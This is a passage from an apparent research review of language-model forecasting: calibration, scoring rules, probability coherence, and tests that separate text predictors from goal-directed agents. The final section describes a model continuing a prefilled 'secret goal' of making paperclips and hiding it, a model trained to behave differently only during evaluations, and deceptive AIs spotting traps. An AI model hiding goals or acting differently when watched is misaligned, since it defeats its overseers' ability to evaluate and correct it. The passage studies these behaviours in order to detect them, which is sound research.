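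They also split a Claude Opus model's Brier score of 0.193 into the parts described earlier. Its reliability (squared calibration error) was 0.012, its resolution was 0.034, and the uncertainty of the questions was 0.215. Removing all the calibration error would lower the score only to 0.181. A perfect forecaster would have a resolution of 0.215, more than six times the model's. The model's main weakness was therefore poor discrimination, meaning that its probabilities did little to separate the events that happened from those that didn't.

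Li and colleagues say these questions fall after the models' training cutoffs, but they list cutoffs later than 30 June 2025 for three of the four Claude models, one as late as January 2026. Some outcomes could have been in the training data. This probably made little difference, because the one Claude model with an earlier cutoff, Opus 4.1, had the best score, and all four did slightly worse on questions from before 2025, whose outcomes they could have memorised.

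The Claude models also tended to make the same mistakes. On the newer questions, the average correlation between their squared errors was 0.75, so averaging their forecasts would help less than averaging forecasts with independent errors.

### Forecasts with search, against the market

Search makes a large difference. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 tuned models on 230 Polymarket events from March to June 2026. Each model forecast the same event on several dates, either from memory or with tools that included a search of news articles dated no later than the forecast. The Brier scores are much higher than in tests with yes–no questions because most of the events had more than two possible outcomes and the score covers all of them. Accuracy is how often the outcome that the model rated most probable occurred.

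| Forecaster | Brier, no search | Accuracy, no search | Brier, search | Accuracy, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.650 | 47.0% | 0.554 | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.698 | 43.9% | 0.564 | 57.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.725 | 40.3% | 0.589 | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.805 | 34.3% | 0.655 | 47.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.896 | 32.4% | 0.699 | 42.0% |
| Even split | 0.771 | 22.9% | 0.771 | 22.9% |
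| Market price | 0.498 | 64.5% | 0.498 | 64.5% |

Without search, gpt-oss-120b picked the right outcome more often than chance, but its Brier score was worse than that of an even split because overconfidence worsened the score by more than its ability to discriminate improved it. With search, every model beat the even split, though the score for gpt-oss-120b is hard to interpret because about 19 percent of its forecasts were unusable and Ye and colleagues replaced them with even splits. GPT-5.6 Sol got the best score of all, 0.546, when it could carry notes from one date to the next, but carrying notes helped only six of the 12 models.

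No model matched the market, and the gap widened as events unfolded. Between the first and last thirds of an event's forecast dates, the models' average Brier score with search improved from 0.670 to 0.606, while the market's improved from 0.597 to 0.438. Traders may have had information that was missing from the news archive, so part of the gap may reflect better information rather than better judgement. But Ye and colleagues excluded events where the market had been almost certain of the correct outcome. This removed some of the market's best forecasts and kept its confident mistakes, so the true gap could be larger.

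Comparisons with skilled human forecasters need recent data because models change quickly. Li and colleagues cite 2025 results from ForecastBench in which experts beat the leading models of the time, but those results don't cover models such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### When a weaker forecast is still useful

A model that forecasts worse than a market can still improve the market's forecast. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, adjust an external forecast g towards a model's forecast f:

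combined forecast = g + λ × (f − g)

If y is the outcome, the value of λ with the lowest expected Brier score is

λ = −E[(f − g)(g − y)] / E[(f − g)²]

where E means the average over questions. The best λ is positive when the model tends to be higher than the market on questions where the market is too low, and lower where the market is too high.

For example, suppose a market gives every question 70 percent, when half of the questions have a true probability of 80 percent and the other half 60 percent. A model gives the first half 90 percent and the second half 30 percent. The market's expected Brier score is 0.21 and the model's is 0.25, so the market is the better choice if only one can be used. But combining them with the best λ, 0.3, produces forecasts of 76 and 58 percent and a score of 0.201. The combination beats the market because the model, though badly calibrated, gives higher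 probabilities to the more likely events, while the market gives every event the same probability.

Tiwari and colleagues tested this on 4,974 yes–no questions with external forecasts from markets, groups of human forecasters and statistical methods. They used four tuned models from the gpt-oss and Llama families, without search. The best model had a Brier score of 0.095, compared with 0.076 for the external forecasts after recalibration. Combining the sources, with weights learned from earlier questions, gave 0.073. That is an improvement of 3.4 percent on the external forecast, with a 95 percent interval from 1.8 to 4.9 percent. In a separate test on 1,173 later questions the gain was similar in size, but its interval included zero. (The 0.095 can't be compared with the 0.183 of the best Claude model in the Polymarket study, because the questions differ.)

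The models helped most where few people had made forecasts. Their combined weight averaged 20 percent in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation and 3 percent in the quarter with the most. Across all Polymarket questions, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. The models' stated confidence did not help identify when they would beat the external forecast.

Showing the models the external forecast before they answered cut the benefit of combining their forecasts with it by about half, probably because their answers moved towards it and added less independent information. This complicates Paleka and colleagues' proposal to give models the market price. Giving a model the price may improve its score but make its forecast less useful to someone who already has the price.

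### How stated probabilities go wrong

All these forecasts are stated probabilities, and tuned models tend to state only a few different values. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, collected 13,056 probabilities from each of several models. The models that wrote their probabilities as text used fewer than 100 distinct values, and those without special training used only a handful. Rounding a calibrated forecast to the nearest 10 percentage points adds at most 0.0025 to its expected Brier score, but the loss of detail matters more for rare events, where a forecaster may need to distinguish a risk of 1 percent from one of 0.1 percent.

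Systematic bias is more damaging, and its direction varies between tests. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) cites three studies in which forecasts of real events were often overconfident, meaning too far from 50 percent. Turtel and colleagues' results suggest underconfidence. Only 28.5 percent of their test questions resolved "yes", but gpt-oss-120b gave far fewer low probabilities before extra training than after it. In Igoe and colleagues' study, half of the statements were true, and the models' probabilities were generally too low.

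Part of this last error may come from the test. The statements concern biology experiments, such as whether a drug raises the activity of a gene, and in one source dataset only about 9 percent of measurements were significant. Starting from a low probability may therefore be sensible for biology but wrong for this test, which Igoe and colleagues deliberately balanced between true and false statements. However, telling the models to start from 50 percent improved calibration only modestly and made them worse at ranking the statements, so a poor prior is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

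Researchers can also adjust forecasts after the model has made them. The simplest methods fit a curve that converts stated probabilities into better-calibrated ones without changing the forecasts' ranking. Dai and colleagues instead train a small language model that takes the question and the original forecast as input. They train it on outcomes and on the spread of human forecasts. The spread shows how firmly people held their view, which can't be inferred from a single outcome. Dai and colleagues report that this method usually improves both calibration and accuracy. Because the small model's input includes the question, some of the gain may come from information it already contains about the subject.

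### Training on proper scoring rules

Rewarding correct answers makes a model overconfident, as earlier sections described. A developer can avoid this by having the model state a probability and rewarding it with a proper scoring rule. Training may still make the model almost certain to write one number, such as "0.3", but this is harmless because the number itself expresses the uncertainty about the event.

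Turtel and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b in this way on 7,076 questions, each with summaries of news from before the forecast date. The model answered each question eight times, and training raised the probability of the answers that scored above the average of the eight. Turtel and colleagues left out the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, since it would weaken the incentive to report honest probabilities. They repeated the training with five proper scoring rules and tested the resulting models on 965 other questions.

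| Reward | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log score | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical score | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) score | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) score | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

AUROC measures how well the forecasts rank events that happened above those that didn't. Four of the five rewards cut ECE by about half or more, but none raised AUROC by as much as 0.03. The training therefore improved calibration much more than discrimination.

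All five rules reward honest forecasts, but they weight errors differently across the probability scale. Beta(8,8) puts almost all its weight near 50 percent. A small error at 10 percent counts less than a thousandth as much as the same error at 50 percent, which probably explains why the rule barely improved ECE on questions that mostly resolved "no". The other four rules produced similar results, and some of the differences between them may be due to chance because the main comparison used one training run for each rule.

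### Calibration in a new field

Igoe and colleagues tested whether a model keeps these gains in an unfamiliar subject. Their task resembles forecasting but doesn't involve future events. The model reads the results of up to 16 related experiments and gives the probability that a hypothesis is true. The answer comes from an experiment that was already published. The researchers kept that result out of the prompt, but a model could have seen it in pretraining.

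Without special training, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the hypotheses reasonably well, with AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737, but their Brier scores were no better than the 0.25 of a forecaster who always says 50 percent. Igoe and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3 30B on proper scoring rules. The most accurate version, which outputs a single number instead of text, reached an AUROC of 0.820 and a Brier score of 0.177. The versions that output a probability as text were less accurate but had about half the calibration error of the single-number version.

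The researchers also trained the single-number version on two of the three fields and tested it on the third. It kept 70 percent of the fully trained version's performance on drug responses but only 26 percent on links between genes and traits. Its calibration carried over to the new field without its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones.

This is weak evidence that calibration is a general skill. Half of the hypotheses in each of the three fields were true, so a model that learned only to stay near 50 percent when unsure would be well calibrated in all of them. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that this balance may explain the result. A stronger test would evaluate the model in a new field where, say, only one hypothesis in ten is true.

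### Base models and future events

The evidence that base models are better calibrated than tuned ones comes mainly from questions with known answers, so it may not apply to future events. Researchers can get a forecast from a base model by showing it a list of resolved questions, adding an unresolved one and reading the token probability of "Yes". That probability is the model's estimate of how such a list would continue. If the people who compile these lists prefer dramatic questions that resolved "yes", the model could predict the text perfectly and still overestimate the chance of the event.

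The forecasting results above don't show whether this happens, because the teams led by Li, Tiwari, Ye and Turtel all used stated probabilities from tuned models. Turtel and colleagues call their starting point the "base model", but it is gpt-oss-120b as released, which OpenAI had already tuned. The four teams' results show how well tuned models forecast, but not whether tuning made the forecasts better or worse.

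A direct comparison of training stages would need a model family with every stage available, such as OLMo 2, and questions about events after its training data ends. At each stage, researchers could record both the probability the model assigns to the token "Yes" and the probability it states. They should also include the same dated news in the prompts at every stage, because a base model may not be able to use a search tool, and a later model that can search might then seem better calibrated only because it had better evidence.

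## Whether a model's probabilities agree with one another

A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could have produced all of them. If a model gives a 60 percent chance that a treaty will be in force by 2040 and a 50 percent chance that it won't, the two figures can't both be right. Researchers can't score either forecast until 2040, but they can test coherence without knowing the outcome, because the rules of probability determine how the answers to related questions must fit together. In 2026 the best models broke these rules only slightly, while others still gave a statement and its negation probabilities whose sum was far from 1.

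### The rules and the betting argument

Most tests check four rules (the martingale test, described earlier, checks a different one):

- Negation: P(A) + P(not A) = 1.
- Conjunction: P(A and B) is no greater than P(A) and no greater than P(B).
- Conditionals: P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A given B).
- Paraphrase: two questions with the same meaning get the same probability.

The classic argument for these rules treats each probability as the price at which the model should buy or sell a ticket that pays 1.00 if the event happens. If the model gives an event 0.60 and its negation 0.50, an opponent can sell it both tickets for 1.10. Exactly one ticket pays, so the opponent always pays out 1.00 and keeps 0.10. If the two prices added up to 0.90, the opponent would buy both tickets instead. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed profit a Dutch book.

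The other rules work the same way. If a model gives "rain and wind" 0.40 but "rain" only 0.30, the opponent sells it the "rain and wind" ticket, buys the "rain" ticket and gains 0.10. If it rains with wind, the two payouts cancel, and if it rains without wind, the opponent collects another 1.00.

A model's conditional probabilities can conflict with its other probabilities. Suppose a model gives A 0.50, B given A 0.60, and "A and B" 0.40, although the first two imply 0.30. The opponent sells the model a ticket on "A and B" for 0.40 and spends 0.30 on six-tenths of a ticket on A. If A doesn't happen, neither ticket pays. If A happens, the opponent collects 0.60 and uses it to buy a ticket on B at the price the model quoted in advance, which covers any payout on the first ticket. Either way, the opponent keeps 0.10.

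*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) builds on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that probabilities are coherent if and only if no Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, exists against them. Incoherence also causes avoidable error. If a model assigns 0.60 to an event and 0.50 to its negation, replacing these with 0.55 and 0.45 lowers the sum of the two squared errors by 0.005, whether or not the event happens.

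A coherent model can still be wrong about everything. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent. A coherent model's probabilities can also be uninformative. Li and colleagues asked the commercial model Jev which of three labels applied to a passage. They note that a model could pass all their checks by assigning a probability of one third to every label and two thirds to every negation, regardless of the passage.

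### The human pattern

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events in 2025, such as a rainy day and a cold day in England. They combined the separate answers into sums that should equal zero, including these two:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

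All four models deviated from coherence in the same way people do. In people, the first sum, which adds two terms and subtracts two, averages close to zero. The second sum adds one more term than it subtracts, and its average is positive. Sums with two extra added terms are off by about twice as much. The larger models deviated less.

A pull towards one half would explain this pattern. In one theory of human judgement, people imagine a few cases, count how often the event occurs, and mix the result with a prior centred on 0.5. If they imagine eight cases and the prior counts as two more, the average judgement is 0.8 times the underlying probability plus 0.1. An event with probability 0.3 gets 0.34 and its negation gets 0.66. These add up to 1, so a negation test would miss the bias, but the second sum above is 0.1 instead of 0. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) describes the same combination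 in people. Their probabilities for an event and its complement add up to 1 on average, but their probabilities for several alternatives add up to too much.

Zhu and Griffiths conjecture that next-token training produces the pull because it resembles Bayesian inference, but their data can't establish this. They also point out that a respondent who answered 0.5 to everything would deviate in a similar way, so the pattern alone doesn't show that a model reasons as people do.

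Jev partly fits the pattern. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, instead of 1. It gave single labels an average of 0.38 and "either Y or Z" about 0.62, while coherent probabilities would average 0.33 and 0.67. Both errors are towards one half. But its average for "not X" was almost exactly right, so a general pull towards one half can't be the whole explanation.

The open model Qwen3.8-27B deviated in the opposite direction when Li and colleagues read its first-token probabilities. The probabilities of its three labels added up to 0.71, and in 196 of 480 pairs it answered "no" to both a statement and its negation. When the same model stated its probabilities, it answered "yes" to both in 47 pairs and "no" to both in 10. The direction of the error therefore depends on how researchers obtain the probabilities, as well as on the model.

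### Whether violations predict bad forecasts

If incoherent forecasters are also inaccurate ones, researchers could compare forecasters long before the events resolve. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this with ten checks. They had a language model turn questions from prediction markets and news articles into sets of logically related questions, and put each question to the forecasters separately. Their score is the profit that a trader could guarantee against a market maker who quotes the model's probabilities. For an event with probability p and its negation with probability q, it is

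score = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The probabilities 0.60 and 0.50 add up to 0.10 more than 1 and score 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failure. The probabilities 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.10 less than 1 but score 0.057, because this measure gives the same gap a higher score near 0 and 1.

The table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed four of the checks. It also shows the correlation, across all forecasters, between violation size and Brier score. A positive correlation means less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

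| Check | o1-mini failures, market questions | o1-mini failures, news questions | Correlation, market questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conjunction | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |

The conjunction check is easier to pass because it only requires a probability to fall within limits, while the others require exact agreement. The conditional check predicts accuracy best, perhaps because it is hard to pass without some understanding of how two events are related. A forecaster that always answers 50 percent passes the negation and paraphrase checks but fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not the 0.5 it gives for both events happening.

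Some of the correlation arises because more capable models do better at both tasks. Paleka and colleagues report that error rates on part of MMLU had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores. The conditional check had clearly higher correlations, but the negation check had a lower one on the news questions. The researchers used a small number of forecasters and excluded any with a Brier score worse than 0.25.

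Paleka and colleagues found that making GPT-4o-mini's forecasts more coherent did not reliably make them more accurate. Their system asks the model several related questions, finds the coherent probabilities that a trader would bet on, and returns the corrected answer to the original question. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used to correct them, but not reliably on the others. This fits the earlier arithmetic, which guarantees an improvement for the whole set of answers, not for each one. If the event happens, moving 0.60 to 0.55 makes that forecast worse, and only the larger improvement in the second forecast makes up for it.

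Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger relationship in a narrower task. They gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked, in separate sessions, for the probability that the next day's return would fall in each of 14 overlapping ranges. They measured incoherence as the profit per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee by betting at the model's probabilities. This equals the smallest limit on how far each probability may move that still allows the answers to be made coherent. For the probabilities 0.60 and 0.50, it is 0.05. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for gpt-oss-120b to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while the models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The rank correlation between guaranteed profit and Brier score was 0.91.

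Coherence also depended on the prompt. Adding the company's name or a news headline made gpt-oss-120b less coherent, and irrelevant details could increase its incoherence tenfold. Since the model answered each question in a separate session, a small change in how it processes one prompt can make that answer inconsistent with the others. Adding events to the set can raise the incoherence score but never lower it, so scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable.

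### Frontier models and rewording

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on the law of total probability, which combines the rules for negation and conditionals. In one item, several news sources, some careful and some careless, disagree about whether a factory will close. From the track records in the prompt, the chance that one of them is careful is 0.258. The factory closes with probability 0.114 if that source is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability must be

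0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each probability in a separate request and compared the model's direct answer with the one its other answers implied. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. In log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p, these gaps were 0.08 and 0.12, compared with 0.26 for both Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

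A gap can arise because a model's answers vary with the wording or because its judgements really conflict. To separate the two, Potash asked some questions in three wordings and estimated how much of the gap remained after removing the variation between wordings. The remainder was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.11 for GLM, and GLM's was statistically indistinguishable from zero. These figures give extra weight to large gaps, so they can exceed the averages. Averaging several answers would therefore help GLM much more than Gemini. The estimates come from only 57 items and have wide margins of error.

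The models were nearly perfect on simple problems that stated every number. The largest gaps, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku, came from problems that described probabilities in words such as "usually" and asked about several linked claims at once. Coherence stayed about the same when rewording a question led the models to reason at greater or lesser length.

In every model, larger gaps between its two answers went with larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this is unavoidable, because when two answers conflict, at least one is wrong. The gap is still a useful warning, since a user can compute it without knowing the truth, but it doesn't show which answer to trust. Where the gap was large, the direct answer was usually the less accurate of the two for Gemini and the more accurate for Haiku.

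Li and colleagues report results for another kind of rewording. When there are only three labels, "the label is not X" and "the label is either Y or Z" mean the same thing, but Jev's probabilities for the two statements differed by 0.06 on average, and Qwen's first-token probabilities differed by 0.11.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, changed the context of a claim rather than its wording. They trained classifiers on the internal activations of 12 tuned models to estimate whether a model treats a statement as true, false or neither. They then put each claim P into sentences of the form "Given x, P", where x is a statement the model doesn't reject, and counted how many of these statements left the model's support for P above a threshold. Among claims with similar initial support, those that stayed above the threshold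 for fewer statements also shifted more when a user repeatedly challenged them. This held in 83.3 percent of the pairings of model and subject.

The probabilities from the classifiers were close to coherent, with median distances from coherence of 0.015 to 0.062 depending on the subject. But the classifiers were trained on labelled examples, including labelled conditionals, and some of the coherence may come from that training. The study also uses a logic in which "Given x, P" is neither true nor false when x is false, so its figures aren't comparable with those for ordinary conditional probabilities. The study provides evidence about models' confidence in a claim, but it doesn't test paraphrases.

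### Why next-token training doesn't enforce the rules

After any single prompt, a language model's probabilities are automatically coherent, because the output layer makes them add up to 1 and the chain rule extends them to whole texts. The rules above link answers to different prompts, but log loss compares each prediction only with the text that followed its prompt, not with predictions for other prompts.

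Even a perfect predictor of text can break the negation rule. For example, people might mostly ask "Will the bridge collapse?" about bridges that already look unsafe, and the answer might be "yes" in 30 percent of the documents containing that question. They might ask "Will the bridge stay up?" about ordinary bridges, where the answer is "yes" 95 percent of the time. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 after the first question and 0.95 after the second is calibrated on both. But if a user asks both questions about the same bridge and provides no other information, the two probabilities add up to 1.25 instead of 1.

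Researchers also have to be clear about what the probabilities refer to. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) argues that a model's probabilities for a sentence and its negation add up to less than 1, which exposes the model to a Dutch book. The total should be 1 only if the numbers are probabilities that the sentences are true. If they are the probabilities that the model writes each sentence, a good predictor's total should be below 1, because other text could come next instead.

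Training can still encourage coherence indirectly. The same weights produce every answer, and the model may learn one estimate for all the related questions more easily than a separate answer to each. Training on outcomes with a proper scoring rule should help more. If each version of a question comes with the same evidence, the best answer to each is its true probability given that evidence, and true probabilities are coherent. The scoring rule penalizes a mismatch between answers only through the errors in the individual answers.

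Some proposals penalise inconsistent probabilities directly. Potash describes Scientist AI, a predictor design from the research organisation LawZero. Its training objective penalises inconsistency among the probabilities assigned to possible explanations of the data. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes a training objective based on Dutch books. Any such objective must be combined with one that rewards accuracy, since a model can be perfectly coherent while giving uninformative answers.

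### When incoherence is the right prediction

People break the rules of probability in predictable ways. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read a description of a woman called Linda that fits the stereotype of a feminist. They thought it more likely that she worked in a bank and was a feminist than that she worked in a bank at all. Psychologists call this violation of the conjunction rule the conjunction fallacy. A model that faithfully predicts what people write should make the same error when the text calls for a typical person's answer, so it can fail a coherence test because it is simulating people accurately.

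*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) tests how well GPT-5 simulates people's probability judgements. Shortly before the 2020 American election, participants had judged the chances that Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win particular states and combinations of states. The researchers gave GPT-5 the age, gender, education and home state of 553 participants, along with the original instructions to answer intuitively. People committed the conjunction fallacy, rating a combination of events as more likely than one of those events alone, in 58.5 percent of their judgements of combined events, compared with 18.8 percent for GPT-5. The sum of the probabilities given to the two candidates in one state differed from 1 by an average of 0.248 for people and 0.00004 for GPT-5.

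GPT-5 was therefore much more coherent than the people it was supposed to simulate, just as models in earlier tests gave the melting point of aluminium too accurately. But its near-perfect totals are less impressive than they look, because the six questions about single states came first and the model had access to its last seven answers. It could calculate Trump's chance in Ohio by subtracting the figure it had already given for Biden. The human participants had similar help, and their totals were still far off.

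The study used only prompts that asked for a participant's answers. To separate simulation from faulty reasoning, researchers need to ask about the same events in two ways. One prompt should ask what a described person would answer, and the other should ask for the model's best estimates and require them to obey the rules of probability. Each answer should come from a separate session, so that the model can't copy or subtract. Three kinds of model would then give different results:

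| Model | Asked for a person's answers | Asked for its best estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Simulates people and can apply the rules | Fallacies at the human rate | Few fallacies |
| Applies the rules whatever the prompt | Few fallacies | Few fallacies |
| Can't apply the rules reliably | Many fallacies | Many fallacies |

The events should be new, because the Linda problem and its solution appear in many textbooks. A model that faithfully simulates people should break the rules of probability on the same questions as they do, and by similar amounts. Matching the human rate of fallacies is not enough. If a model gives "A and B" 0.30 and A 0.32 on average, random variation of a few points will often reverse their order, and the model will seem to commit the fallacy without simulating anyone.

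## Tests that separate a simulator from a goal-directed agent

A model that predicts people well can write as a person with goals would, so text that sounds goal-directed is weak evidence that the model has goals of its own. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from Claude Opus 4. The researchers asked the model what made it different from other AI assistants and wrote the start of its reply themselves, including a thought about not revealing "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips" and a plan to keep this hidden. Making paperclips is a common example of a bad goal in stories of AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's tuning encouraged this goal. The model was more likely predicting what an AI with a secret goal would say. A useful test therefore has to measure behavior that would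 differ between a simulator and an agent.

### What stated preferences show

In 2022, Perez and colleagues reported that models' stated preferences became more agent-like as the models got larger and received more training on human feedback. Critics asked how to distinguish these preferences from predictions of the expected answer. Defenders of the tests conceded that the models were probably predicting, but argued that the trend still mattered because it showed what kind of character the models were predicting, and even a simulated agent can do harm if it has access to real tools.

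The critics had a stricter standard for agency. A model with hidden goals should depart from good prediction in ways that consistently push towards some outcome. For example, a model might be well calibrated on most forecasting questions, but when a high forecast would discourage AI regulation, it might give 70 percent to events that happen half the time. This standard is better in principle but hard to apply. Tuned models often depart from good prediction by being overconfident, and slanted training text could produce the same bias without any goal. The researcher also has to guess which outcome to look for.

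### Telling the model what others do

Alignment researchers have proposed testing how a model responds to reliable information about what most AI assistants do. A predictor that plays a helpful assistant is estimating what such an assistant would write, so this information should change its output. It should have less effect on an agent that is trying to be helpful.

Suppose a model recommends the train over the plane in half its replies, and we then add good evidence to the prompt that 90 percent of assistants recommend the train. A predictor should raise its rate most of the way to 90 percent, while an agent should raise its rate only as far as other assistants' advice is evidence that the train is better. Since both should recommend the train more often, the test is more useful for ranking several models than for classifying one. It also fails if the model treats the added information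 as false.

A cleaner test would use an arbitrary habit, such as whether assistants call the person in an example Anna or Maria, because other assistants' choice of name is not evidence about what is helpful. Tuned models may adopt whatever a prompt mentions, so the researcher would also need a control prompt that attributes the habit to a different group, such as novelists. A model that predicts assistants should respond much more to the prompt about assistants, while one that just repeats hints should respond to both.

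The closest evidence comes from experiments that put the information into training instead of the prompt. Marks and colleagues describe one in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model responded in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. In another, researchers trained Llama Nemotron on documents claiming that Llama Nemotron adds type hints (labels for the kind of data a program handles) to its code only during evaluations. The model then added them when it was told or could infer that it was being evaluated. This is what a predictor would do, but the Pangolin result is weaker evidence because an agent that knew the fact and was following instructions would also respond in German.

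The distinction matters in practice even when both systems are dangerous. One model might conceal a goal of its own, while another predicts the text of an AI with a concealed goal. If both are given convincing evidence that most such AIs have a different goal, the goal that the predictor displays should change, but the agent's actual goal should not. A developer may be able to repair the predictor by changing its estimate of whose text it is predicting.

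### A history of bad behaviour

Another test fills the prompt with examples of the model behaving badly. A predictor should continue the pattern, because the examples are evidence that the text has a bad author, while an agent that aims to behave well should do so despite them. The closest experiments use histories of mistakes rather than misconduct.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn the prompt named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. They scored only whether each new answer correctly updated the previous total, so an inherited error didn't count against the model. Even with a perfect history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start. It fell further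 as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Using larger models did not reduce this effect of earlier errors, but models that reasoned before answering did not show it.

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect on harder problems. Across 11 models and eight reasoning tasks, failed attempts in the prompt lowered performance by 10 to 20 percent, and the new errors were similar in structure to the old ones. Neither outside feedback nor the model's own successful checks removed the effect. A high success rate on a problem may not protect a model. *Pigeonholing* (2026) measured models' accuracy on individual problems, with and without two mistakes in their earlier turns. The rank correlation between the two accuracies was only 0.13 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

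Sinha and colleagues suggest that next-token training causes the effect, since mistakes usually follow mistakes in a text by an error-prone author. But a failed attempt can also mislead someone who is trying to solve the problem, and a model may copy parts of it. Testing with earlier misconduct instead of earlier mistakes would separate these explanations better. For example, rude but correct replies to geography questions wouldn't mislead the model about geography, so confusion wouldn't explain why its next reply was also rude.

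The results for reasoning models are also consistent with both a simulator and a goal-directed agent. In the running-total task, a model that reasons can redo the addition and ignore how its earlier answers look, whether it is an agent or a predictor of careful work. If a tuned model stayed polite after a rude history, this might only show that its developers had trained it on such cases.

### Counting the characters in the samples

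When a prompt leaves the author uncertain, a calibrated predictor should spread its samples over all the authors who fit the prompt. Suppose 30 percent of those authors would answer "yes" to a question and the rest "no". If a researcher asks the predictor this question in 20 separate sessions, all 20 answers will agree with probability 0.7²⁰ + 0.3²⁰, or about 0.0008. An agent answers as a single author, so if it has a settled view, it will give the same answer every time.

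This difference could help researchers find rare behaviour. Suppose they tempt a model to misbehave by making it look as if nobody is watching, and 99 percent of deceptive AIs would recognise the trap. If the model is one of that 99 percent, repeating the trap will probably never catch it. If it is a predictor of deceptive AIs in general, about 1 percent of its samples should show the misbehaviour. The chance of seeing at least one case in 500 samples would then be above 99 percent.

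Varied answers don't rule out an agent, because some agents have good reason to randomise, such as a patrol that has to inspect servers unpredictably. Asking the question twice in each session would help distinguish such an agent from a predictor. A predictor of people with stable views should give varied answers across sessions but matching answers within each one. An agent that says "yes" at random 30 percent of the time would give matching answers in only 58 percent of sessions (0.7² + 0.3²). The second question needs different wording, since a model could otherwise copy its first answer.

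Identical answers don't rule out a predictor, because a detailed prompt may leave only one plausible author. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) gave a tuned Gemma 3 model 15 paragraph-length character descriptions and used its choices to estimate how much it valued each of 500 tasks under each description. The researchers then selected characters whose preferences differed measurably from the default assistant's. A researcher who tested only one of these characters could mistake that character's consistent preferences for the model's fixed goals.

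The most serious problem is that tuned models can give the same answer repeatedly for reasons unrelated to goals. GPT-4o often answers "42" when asked for a random number, but this hardly suggests that it is pursuing an outcome that 42 would bring about. The test therefore works best on base models, which there is less reason to suspect of having goals. For a tuned model, a better sign of a goal would be choices that lead to the same outcome when the wording, format and available actions all change.

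### Predicting against acting

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) argue that tuning turns predictors into agents and makes them worse at prediction. They compared base versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with versions tuned on human preferences, using nine collections of text that included web pages, scientific papers and conversations with chatbots. The tuned models had consistently higher perplexity, even on the conversations. Training both versions further on the same kinds of text did not close the gap. Cao and colleagues also found that instruction tuning raised log loss on human text in newer model families.

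Li and colleagues then drew 100 responses to each of 80 short prompts. They sampled the base models more conservatively, so that both sets of responses had a similar variety of short phrases. On average, the most common ten-word sequence for a prompt appeared in 60 percent of the tuned models' responses. They lined up the responses with a program biologists use to compare genetic sequences. The tuned models' responses repeated long phrases, which Li and colleagues call anchor spans, word for word and in the same order, with more varied text in between. The base models' responses had no such structure.

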